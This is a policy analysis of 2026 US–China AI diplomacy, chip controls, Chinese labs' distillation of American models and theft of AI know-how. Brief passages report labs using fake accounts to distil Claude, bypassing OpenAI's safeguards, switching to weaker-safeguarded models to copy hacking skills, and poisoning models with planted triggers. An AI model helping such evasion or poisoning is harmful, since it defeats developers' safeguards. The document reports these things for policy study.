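The leaders met again on November 19, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by Xinhua, is vaguer. It reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not describe this as an agreement or mention military decisions. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Xinhua report mentions a session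 of the AI Dialogue, which was due by the end of that month.

| Subject | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors | May | Plan announced by Bessent |
| AI Dialogue | September | Both governments published it |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Both governments published it, without operating rules |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | September | Both governments said they would speed up work on it |
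| Joint prevention of AI misuse | September | Agreed, according to China's foreign minister |
| Humans in military decisions | November | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November | Press report only |

The foreign minister's claim appears in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), and the phrase about guardrails appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It would be unwise to rely heavily on either. Trump warned on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so binding limits seem a long way off.

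### Whether a lead helps the negotiators

Many supporters of chip controls also want an agreement with China eventually, but they want a large lead first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a 2024 essay quoted in the Cairo Review. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits, until its adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world." Bessent made a similar argument in May, when he said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead.

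The record so far doesn't fit this theory very well. The American lead was probably larger in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, than in 2026, when Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Singer instead attributes the change to Chinese institutions beginning to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Two countries that have dangerous models, or soon will, have more to discuss. But this comparison covers only two rounds of talks, and in 2026 both leaders also wanted to preserve a trade truce.

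A large lead can make the most ambitious agreements harder to reach. Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would build anything more capable than today's best American model. With an 18-month gap, American labs would have to pause for 18 months, while the limit wouldn't affect Chinese labs until they had caught up. Washington would be more likely to accept the deal if the gap were four months, because it would give up a smaller lead. A large lead is more useful if the United States wants to slow down by itself, since it could stop for a year to make a system safe without being overtaken.

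A lead may also frighten the country that is behind. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might consider attacking data centres or moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of this, but the danger would presumably grow with the expected advantage. Beijing has also publicly objected to the pursuit of such an advantage. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage," according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

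The Cairo Review goes further and claims that chip controls make progress on AI safety impossible. That claim is weaker after the events of November 2026. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips on November 16, and three days later Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI risks. The controls may still affect what Beijing is willing to offer, since they dominated China's agenda in Geneva and Beijing had answered earlier controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the détente.

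Leverage also requires a willingness to trade, and many people who call the controls leverage would never relax them. The Heritage Foundation wants Trump to preserve America's technological advantage rather than trade it for short-term stability. Singer, who favours talks, would reject any deal that gave China chips in return for safety promises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* warns that Beijing could use the new investment board to seek looser restrictions in exchange for purchases. These positions are reasonable, but they mean the controls serve to slow China down and give American negotiators little to offer.

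Offering the chips Washington already permits would not win many concessions from Beijing either. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, and Graylin reports that Beijing makes its companies seek approval before buying them. The black-market price of stronger chips suggests that China would value them far more, but selling them would undo much of what the controls achieve. A promise to leave existing rules unchanged for a year might be a better offer, since Washington could withdraw it if Beijing broke the deal.

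The size of the American lead in AI hardly matters for the agreements now within reach, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep hacking tools from criminals and to learn quickly about a runaway AI system. Waiting for a lead of one to two years, which Anthropic thinks possible by 2028, would leave both countries without working arrangements while the first models capable of dangerous hacking spread.

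### Verification, and agreements that need little trust

Inspectors would have much more trouble counting forbidden AI models than missiles, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work. Satellites can show how large a site is and roughly how much power it uses, as in Epoch AI's study of the Horinger campus, but not what software is running. A developer can also keep its best model for internal use, as Anthropic does. Inspection results can also go out of date because, as Singer points out, developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them.

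Closer inspection would solve some of this but would expose trade secrets. To confirm that a lab was not training a forbidden model, an inspector might need to see its code, training records or weights, which lab security is meant to protect. An agreement on the pace of research would therefore depend heavily on each side's statements about its own work, and neither government has much reason to believe the other's.

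Some agreements can work even if neither country trusts the other to comply. China benefits from keeping its most capable hacking models away from criminals even if American companies are careless with theirs, so it has a reason to keep a promise to do so whatever Washington does. Sharing testing methods can work for the same reason. A Chinese lab can use a better method to find flaws in its own models, whether or not American officials trust the results it reports.

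A ban on publishing dangerous weights would be unusually easy to check, because any violation would be public. American and British government institutes already test Chinese open models. They could check for violations by downloading the models Chinese labs release and running the agreed tests. The governments would still have to agree on what counts as dangerous. This approach would also miss secret models, though those are less available to terrorists.

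Warnings about incidents require little trust. American officials can compare a warning with what they see on their own networks, and they lose little by listening. The main risk is false reassurance, since Beijing could deny responsibility for an attack it had ordered. By contrast, nobody outside an army can tell whether a person really approved a strike that an AI system recommended. The November understanding on military decisions therefore depends on each government's fear of losing control of its own weapons.

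Diplomacy of this kind takes little effort compared with policing chip exports. To make the incident channel useful, the two governments have to agree which events require a call, name technically competent people to answer it, and rehearse. That would take a small team a few months, though some of its members would probably come from the offices that test models for the US government. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they could publish the channel's operating rules without either side giving up any chips.

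## How much Chinese progress depends on American know-how

The four positions differ first on why Chinese labs are only months behind. At a hearing on April 16, 2026, Mahmood urged the House Select Committee on China to view Chinese companies' successes increasingly in the context of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. The report the committee published that day, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), was closer to Mahmood's view.

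A lab depends on American know-how only to the extent that it would progress more slowly without it. This is much harder to establish than whether the lab takes American know-how, because a lab may copy work it can't do or work it could do given more time, and the amount copied doesn't show which. There is now plenty of evidence that Chinese companies take American know-how, but very little on how far behind they would be without it.

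Much of what Chinese labs know about AI came from America legally. Google researchers published the original form of distillation in 2015 and the Transformer in 2017. No policy can make those papers secret, so the policy mix depends on the know-how that American companies still try to keep secret.

### Stolen secrets

The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's. According to the House Select Committee on China, he took more than 1,000 files from Google while secretly serving as chief technology officer of an AI start-up in China. His conviction on 14 counts was the first in the United States for AI-related economic espionage.

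Many of the files concerned chips, and Toner points out that a stolen chip design is of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory. TSMC runs nearly all of those factories. The theft was large, but it does little to explain the quality of Chinese language models.

The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took something closer to what a rival lab would want, but nothing public links the hacker to China. The New York Times, which revealed the theft in 2024, reported that OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Toner also mentions an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. The hackers, whom Toner does not identify, took four terabytes of data, much of it probably good enough to train advanced models.

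These cases certainly understate the total. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a company that isn't watching may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for about a year. Prosecutors could arrest Ding because he lived in California, but a hacker in China will probably never face an American jury. And an employee can pass on a secret in conversation without leaving any record.

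Yet undiscovered thefts are not evidence of how much theft has helped Chinese labs. To show that theft affected a Chinese model, an investigator would have to trace a stolen secret to the lab that built the model, find that the lab used the secret, and judge how soon the lab would have had the idea anyway. No public case gets past the first step. Stolen secrets may explain much of China's progress, but people who believe they do are relying on a general view of Chinese espionage rather than on evidence about AI.

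Motive is a further clue. Lohn, a colleague of Toner's who studies AI and cybersecurity, argued in April 2026 that China had until recently had limited reasons to steal AI. Beijing blocks American chatbots at home, and its companies had not yet bought any of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell them. Lohn thinks Chinese leaders may fear relying on technology that a foreign supplier could cut off or secretly tamper with. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can give a model a hidden trigger. (That fear would put Beijing off running a stolen model more than it would put a Chinese lab off using a stolen method.)

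Lohn thinks the motives for theft are now growing, mostly because the best models help hackers. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so China could not find out what the model could do without stealing it. The company also held a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws that any intelligence service would want. Lohn also expects know-how to become easier to steal, because companies are writing down for their AI agents what only experienced staff used to know, and an intruder can copy a document much more easily than an engineer's judgement.

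If Lohn is right, theft may explain more about the Chinese models of 2028 than it does about those of 2026, so the case for lab security should rest mainly on what China is likely to try next. But Lohn mostly describes the motives of the Chinese state. A start-up racing its competitors has its own reasons to take American know-how, as the evidence on distillation shows.

### How much distillation there has been

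American companies can see distillation in their own records because the Chinese labs have to send their questions to American servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

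Anthropic's September update, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives separate counts of exchanges for five labs, totaling about 190 million.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Use, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7; building research tools |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Answering its own customers; training |
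| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Answering its own customers; training |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up data it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | Turning its users' sessions into training data |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. Moonshot's total is larger than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Some of the growth since February is new traffic, but some may be older traffic that Anthropic only later traced to a particular lab. Alibaba's figure rose from 29 million in the letter to 151 million in the September update, and the two cover overlapping months.

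Anthropic has a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check its records, but other sources support its account. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's staff had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to collect its models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek's R1 reasoned in similar patterns and phrases. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, though not all the attacks it saw came from China. Reuters has reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, which provide evidence that does not depend on an American lab's records.

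The committee also looked into companies that resell access to American models in China. One of them, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" as a main use of its service and lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among its customers. Another handles over $1 million worth of model use a day. Much of that probably comes from people who just want a good chatbot, but a lab could easily hide its distillation in a market this large.

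Chinese critics mostly dispute how the Americans describe the practice. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who, like Xiao Qian, calls distillation a common industry technique. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic has since accused of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Whether or not the practice is fair, there is little reason to doubt that several Chinese labs distil American models on a large scale.

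### How much distillation helps

If each of the 190 million exchanges held 1,000 words of useful text (an assumed but plausible figure), the total would be 190 billion words. Leading labs train their models on many trillions of words, so this would be a modest addition to their raw text. But labs need much less text for the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out long tasks, and good examples are scarce. A staff of 10,000 people, each writing 1,000 words every working day, would take about 76 years to write 190 billion words.

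Distillation could therefore save a lab a lot of work at one stage of training but very little at the others. Toner doubts that it is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, and considers several other factors at least as important.

Toner gave that assessment in April, when Anthropic had reported about a twelfth as many exchanges as it had by September. The new figures are a reason to think distillation contributes somewhat more than it seemed to then. But they don't overturn the assessment, because Toner mainly argues that a lab needs algorithms, chips and able staff no matter how much training data it collects.

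The best evidence that Chinese progress does depend on American know-how comes from Anthropic's own experiments, which showed that distillation could substantially improve a model's reasoning, coding and agent work with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. The model also improved in subjects the exchanges barely covered. But Anthropic did not publish the size of these gains, so nobody can convert them into months of progress.

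Some Chinese labs also use Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba's staff used it for work on their computing infrastructure and research on model design, and Z.ai used it to grade its own models' answers and filter training data. A safeguard that makes Claude's answers less useful for training another model would not stop a lab from using Claude to write code. If AI does more of the research in future, access to American models as tools could matter more than distillation.

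Distillation may also make Chinese models look better than they are. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned in an April memo that companies could use it to release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. That would help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro looked so much stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen than on CAISI's. But tuning a model to well-known tests would produce the same pattern, so the difference is weak evidence of distillation.

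Moonshot and DeepSeek also answered some customers' requests with Claude, which makes their own models harder to evaluate. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service at that time may have been partly testing Claude. Evaluators can avoid this by downloading a model's weights and running it themselves.

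Distillation also has a limit, since a lab that did nothing else would always trail the model it was copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Z.ai turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, though it might have been further behind without the copying.

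### What Chinese labs have worked out for themselves

The best evidence of independent ability is a technique that Chinese researchers published first and others then adopted. Chan gives several examples of Chinese techniques, most of which save computing power. DeepSeek designed a form of attention that Z.ai adopted. Moonshot designed another, which lets a model handle up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once with much less computation and memory. Moonshot also trained one of its models to work with very low-precision numbers, which makes it cheaper to run.

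Z.ai is also Chinese, so its choice is weak evidence of how American researchers rate DeepSeek's work. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is a clearer case. For its Tülu 3.1 model in 2025, it used group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek described in its 2024 *DeepSeekMath* paper. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens whatever made some better than the group's average. Older methods usually needed a second model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be, which took more memory and compute.

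These examples show that Chinese labs can invent useful methods, but not what share of Chinese progress comes from such methods. Chinese labs describe much of their work openly, while the top American labs hide theirs, so OpenAI or Google may already have been using some techniques that Chinese researchers published first. The Chinese work would be no less independent in that case, but China would be contributing less to the frontier than its papers suggest.

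The examples also come mostly from one kind of problem, saving compute, which Chinese labs have strong reasons to work on. Chinese labs may be less good at discovering how to train new abilities, which American labs have usually done first.

Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 depends on distillation, and Nathan Lambert reached the same conclusion in his assessment of the model. Moonshot has an interest in denying it, but Anthropic's evidence does not contradict the denial. Anthropic names the versions of Qwen that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers, but refers to Moonshot's models only in general. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so it had probably finished the most expensive part of the training before it collected most of the 23 million exchanges. It could have used them to improve K3 in the last stages of training, or to train K3.1 Pro.

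Evidence that a lab has copied doesn't show that it can't invent, since the same team can do both. A lab needs skilled engineers to turn millions of answers from someone else's model into a better model of its own, and a lab with good methods probably gets more out of each answer. American companies distil their own larger models, and nobody takes this as a sign that they can't do research.

### The argument that China could not compete alone

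The House Select Committee on China went much further than Toner or Chan, concluding that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, access to restricted American chips in foreign data centres, and capabilities stolen from American models.

Three of the four items on this list are hardware. If China could not compete without that hardware, the committee's conclusion would be true even if distillation contributed nothing. The evidence on hardware is strong. The committee cites an estimate that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2025, and would still make 70 times as much in 2026. It also cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, and that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand smuggled chips of the same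 generation. The committee's findings on distillation do not come close to showing that Chinese labs would be uncompetitive without it.

The committee says it uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense that includes conduct existing law may not reach. Under that definition, breaking a website's terms of service and carrying secret files out of Google are both stealing. This is defensible in a report about national strategy, but a reader who takes "steal" in the ordinary sense will think the evidence of espionage is stronger than it is. The committee also says Beijing has some of the best AI engineers in the world.

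Mahmood's paper for the America First Policy Institute puts more weight on know-how, arguing that the state-backed campaign has kept Chinese developers from falling irrecoverably behind. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, makes the more modest claim that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The evidence is enough to support Just Security's claim. Mahmood's would require showing that Chinese labs would by now be years behind without American know-how, and the published techniques count against that.

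It is also unclear whether the Chinese state directs the distillation. The committee points out that the resellers' traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom, which have to cooperate with the authorities. That gives Beijing a way to watch the traffic. But the two companies carry a large share of Chinese internet traffic, so this is weak evidence that Beijing organised the distillation. Toner wants the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the labs coordinate their campaigns, with or without government help, and to look for private emails and memos that set out their plans. Such documents might also show how much the labs think they gain, which outsiders have so far had to guess.

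### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Cutting off a resource is the most direct way to learn how much a lab depends on it, and in autumn 2026 the United States restricted two that Chinese labs used. American labs strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as blows to methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

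Anonymous sources told Reuters that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was delayed partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and that Moonshot might take twice as long between releases if it lost its overseas computing power.

The report that Z.ai delayed an important model after losing access to American models' answers bears most directly on know-how, because a lab that could cheaply replace those answers with its own would have little reason to wait. The report also fits Anthropic's account of Z.ai giving up on Fable a few months earlier. An American company and people familiar with a Chinese one have different interests, so their agreement makes both accounts more believable.

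The report about Moonshot concerns chips and is a forecast, but it would matter a good deal if it came true. Suppose a lab releases a model every four months, and each one is two months behind the American frontier at release. The lag grows from two months to six before the next release, and averages four. If the lab released a model every eight months instead, the lag would grow from two months to ten and average six. The longer interval would add two months to the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

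These reports support few further conclusions. AI companies everywhere miss release dates, and a lab that is late for other reasons may blame American safeguards. The sources also said the safeguards were only part of the reason for Z.ai's delay. Z.ai is not a typical Chinese lab, because the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in January 2025.

The two restrictions also came too close together for outsiders to separate their effects. Doing so would require two similar labs, one that lost both American answers and rented chips and another that lost only the chips. If the first slipped by four months and the second by three, the one-month difference would be a fair estimate of how much time distillation had saved the first lab. No such pair exists, because the safeguards and the chip rule apply to Chinese labs generally. Chinese companies also had other setbacks in the same weeks,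 when Nvidia suspended some chip shipments to China and shareholders sued Alibaba, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026).

Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the week the chip rule came in, according to an Associated Press report, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan 2026). This is a weak counterexample, because Alibaba must have finished most of the training before the rule and could have used the answers it had collected from Claude up to July. Alibaba also has more money than a start-up to replace whatever it loses. It spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital investment in the quarter to September, 60% more than a year earlier, and it designs its own AI chips. Even so, it warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

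A Chinese lab's progress in the first months after a restriction can make its long-run dependence on answers from American models look larger or smaller than it is. Z.ai could hire people to write examples or use its own models as teachers, so the initial delay may exaggerate its dependence. But labs with a large stock of saved answers can keep using them for some time, and the full effect may not appear until the stock is out of date.

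The reports should therefore shift opinions only moderately. Suppose someone thought distillation was equally likely to save a lab like Z.ai a few weeks or several months on each model. If such a report is twice as likely when the saving is several months, that person should now put the chance of several months at two in three. Upcoming releases will be a better test if observers look at the models' quality as well as their release dates.

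### Why each kind of dependence needs its own policy

The strongest evidence is that Chinese labs depend on American chips. There is reasonably good evidence that distillation helps them, though how much it helps is uncertain. Hardly any public evidence connects stolen secrets with a Chinese model, but this finding is the least reliable of the three because successful theft leaves so little trace.

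A policy that deals with one of these will often do nothing about the others. Even if a lab kept its researchers in a guarded compound, a customer with a false name and a stolen credit card could still obtain its models' answers, because the lab sells them to the public. Checking customers more carefully would not stop an employee from describing a training method to a friend in Beijing. The export rules covered neither case. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune in June that they did not apply to unauthorised distillation.

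The measures against distillation are mostly cheap, but they work only if the American labs act together. Otherwise Chinese companies can switch to models with weaker safeguards, as Z.ai did when it moved from Fable. The labs already share some information about attacks. According to Toner, their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of breaking competition law, and guidance from the Justice Department could remove that fear. Lohn says it is uncertain whether distillation breaks the laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. The House committee wants to treat it as industrial espionage and consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the export blacklist.

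If Chinese labs lean heavily on American know-how, where the United States should spend more on security depends on which kind they use. If it is mostly distillation, the money should go to detecting false accounts and sharing what American labs learn about them. If it is mostly secrets, the money should go to vetting staff and limiting who can see the most valuable methods, which costs far more and slows research. These heavier measures are hard to justify on the public record of past thefts alone, so the case for them depends on how much a stolen secret would be worth to a Chinese lab.

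## What a secret is worth to a lab short of chips

A stolen secret saves a Chinese lab the time it would have spent discovering the same thing itself. Aschenbrenner estimated that American secrets are worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. If he is right, stealing them would help a Chinese lab more than most conceivable changes to the chip rules. His estimate depends on how long the secrets would last and how fast AI methods improve, and much of the evidence on both is rough.

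### Turning a delay into compute

The American advantage from a discovery lasts until the discovery leaks or a Chinese lab makes it independently, whichever comes first. That period is the know-how lag. In the earlier example, the discovery leaks after three months and a Chinese lab would have found it independently after eight, so the lag is three months and security can extend it to eight at most.

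Suppose better methods make training *g* times as efficient each year. A lab whose methods are *L* months out of date needs g^(L/12) times as much compute to match a lab with current methods. If *g* is 3, a lab seven months behind needs 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, times as much compute. It would need ten times as much if it were 25 months behind, and 100 times as much if it were 50 months behind.

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is correct for a threefold rate and a lag of two to four years, but the lag is the weak point. American discoveries would have to stay secret for more than two years without any Chinese lab finding them independently. Even then, the benefit of security would be only the part of the lag it adds. In the example above, it adds five months, which is equivalent to having about 1.6 times the compute.

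Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a related idea, an insight's shelf life, which depends on how soon someone else finds the insight and how soon better methods replace it. A training trick that will be obsolete in six months is not worth guarding for longer than that, even if nobody else would have found it for years. Other insights stay useful for longer. For example, a thief who had learned early how to train models on people's judgements of their answers could have improved every model he built afterwards.

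The average capability gap on Epoch AI's index is seven months. Chinese labs also have fewer chips, so their lag in know-how may be shorter or longer than that. On the earlier assumption that American effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lab seven months behind has about 4.3 times less effective compute. If it has a quarter of its rival's chips, the shortage explains nearly the whole gap and the know-how lag is under a month. The lag is about eight months if it has half as many chips as its rival, and almost 16 months if it has the same number.

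Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, so a short lag looks more likely, at least for the smaller Chinese labs. But that lag already reflects any secrets that have leaked, so perfect secrecy might make it longer.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It used a statistical model to relate how well each system predicted text to its size, training data and date, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

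Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a far higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on Artificial Analysis's index, then tracked the least compute any developer had needed to reach each score over time. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average across scores.

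The two rates measure different things. Epoch AI's researchers estimated how much the whole field improved at pre-training. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and included gains from later stages of training. Unlike the leader, followers know the goal is attainable and can train on text from a stronger model. In an early example of distillation, a model named DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Judged by the follower's compute alone, this looks like a thirtyfold improvement in method, but it would have been impossible without the teacher.

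Chinese labs are usually followers, so the higher rate is a good guide to how soon they can reproduce an ability that an American lab has already shown. But it overstates what secrecy could withhold, because it includes gains from distillation, which works through access that American labs sell to the public.

Epoch AI also doubts the method behind the higher rate, because each trend line depends on a handful of models. At one score, the line implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Twelve such months would make a 244-million-fold improvement, so the gap probably has more to do with Grok 4 than with a month's research. Developers also tune newer models to well-known benchmarks. And Scher counted only training compute, which makes reasoning models look more efficient than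 they are, since they use a lot more compute when they answer. But when Scher removed models one at a time to check whether any single one was driving the result, progress at most scores was still fast.

The threefold rate rests on the false assumption that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly distort the result, and Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

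Other estimates mostly fall between these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold gain a year. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got 2.5-fold, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5, though his main source concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than train one. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

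| Estimate | Yearly gain (*g*) | Value of a five-month lag | Value of a seven-month lag | Lag worth 10 times the compute | Lag worth 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, mostly for running models | 2.5 | 1.5x | 1.7x | 30 months | 60 months |
| Pre-training, models of 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.6x | 1.9x | 25 months | 50 months |
| Best guess for all training | 10 | 2.6x | 3.8x | 12 months | 24 months |
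| Catching up, median | 16 | 3.2x | 5.0x | 10 months | 20 months |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 | 5.5x | 11x | 7 months | 13 months |

Someone who trusts the catch-up rates can therefore defend the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range with a lag of under a year. But the same rates make chip controls look weaker. A lab limited to a tenth of the compute that went into today's best model could match that model after 25 months if *g* is 3, but after only ten months if *g* is 16.

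### How much of the progress is secret

The formula assumes an American lab could withhold every improvement, but much of the progress is public. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the threefold rate, which implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to do equally well. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other innovations still left the total below a factor of 100.

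Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing efficiency by training models of different sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could account for. Epoch AI considers the extrapolation heroic, since it runs from small experiments to training runs more than 100,000 times larger.

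Google's researchers published both the Transformer and the Chinchilla result. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress since then came from running published methods on more chips, and labs cannot keep that progress from rivals through secrecy. If public methods account for half of the progress, again on a logarithmic scale, a seven-month lag on the other half is worth 1.4 times the compute at the threefold annual rate, instead of 1.9.

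Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same work. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a lab would need only 1.2 times the compute to make up for a seven-month lag. Byrnes separately counts better data, engineering for particular hardware, and techniques that let models handle longer texts.

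Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, 2.5-fold from engineering and fivefold from learning algorithms. He readily admits that he has never trained a language model, and the split is a guess. Still, it shows that the cost of training can fall very far while the algorithms themselves improve fairly slowly.

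Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the measured gains in algorithmic progress. If so, a lab's datasets may be worth more to a thief than its training methods. The datasets are too large to pass on in conversation, but a rival can recover some of their value by distilling models trained on them.

The public share of progress may also be shrinking. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that followers could slow down substantially if leading companies keep their innovations to themselves. A yearly average also hides large single advances. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A single advance can therefore be worth Aschenbrenner's lower figure for as long as it stays secret.

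### How long rediscovery takes

Reasoning models did not give OpenAI an advantage for long. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, so the know-how lag from the announcement was at most about four months, however DeepSeek did it. The rediscovery time is less certain, because DeepSeek might have needed longer by itself if it relied on reasoning collected from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges. But DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation, which it had published before o1 appeared, so it already had a good part of what it needed.

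OpenAI must also have had the method for some time before it announced anything. If it had kept quiet for eight months, the full lag was a year, equivalent to three times the compute at the threefold rate. The announcement itself revealed that training a model to reason at length before answering works very well. A lab that knows a line of research will succeed can move its best people and most of its spare chips onto it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. For an advance like o1, delaying the release might protect the lead better than guarding the code, though few companies would want to wait.

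Leads over all rivals have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Those rivals include other American labs, whose staff move between companies and socialize with one another, so these leads are poor estimates of how long a lab in Beijing would need to catch up. But they suggest that several teams can now reach similar results within months of one another.

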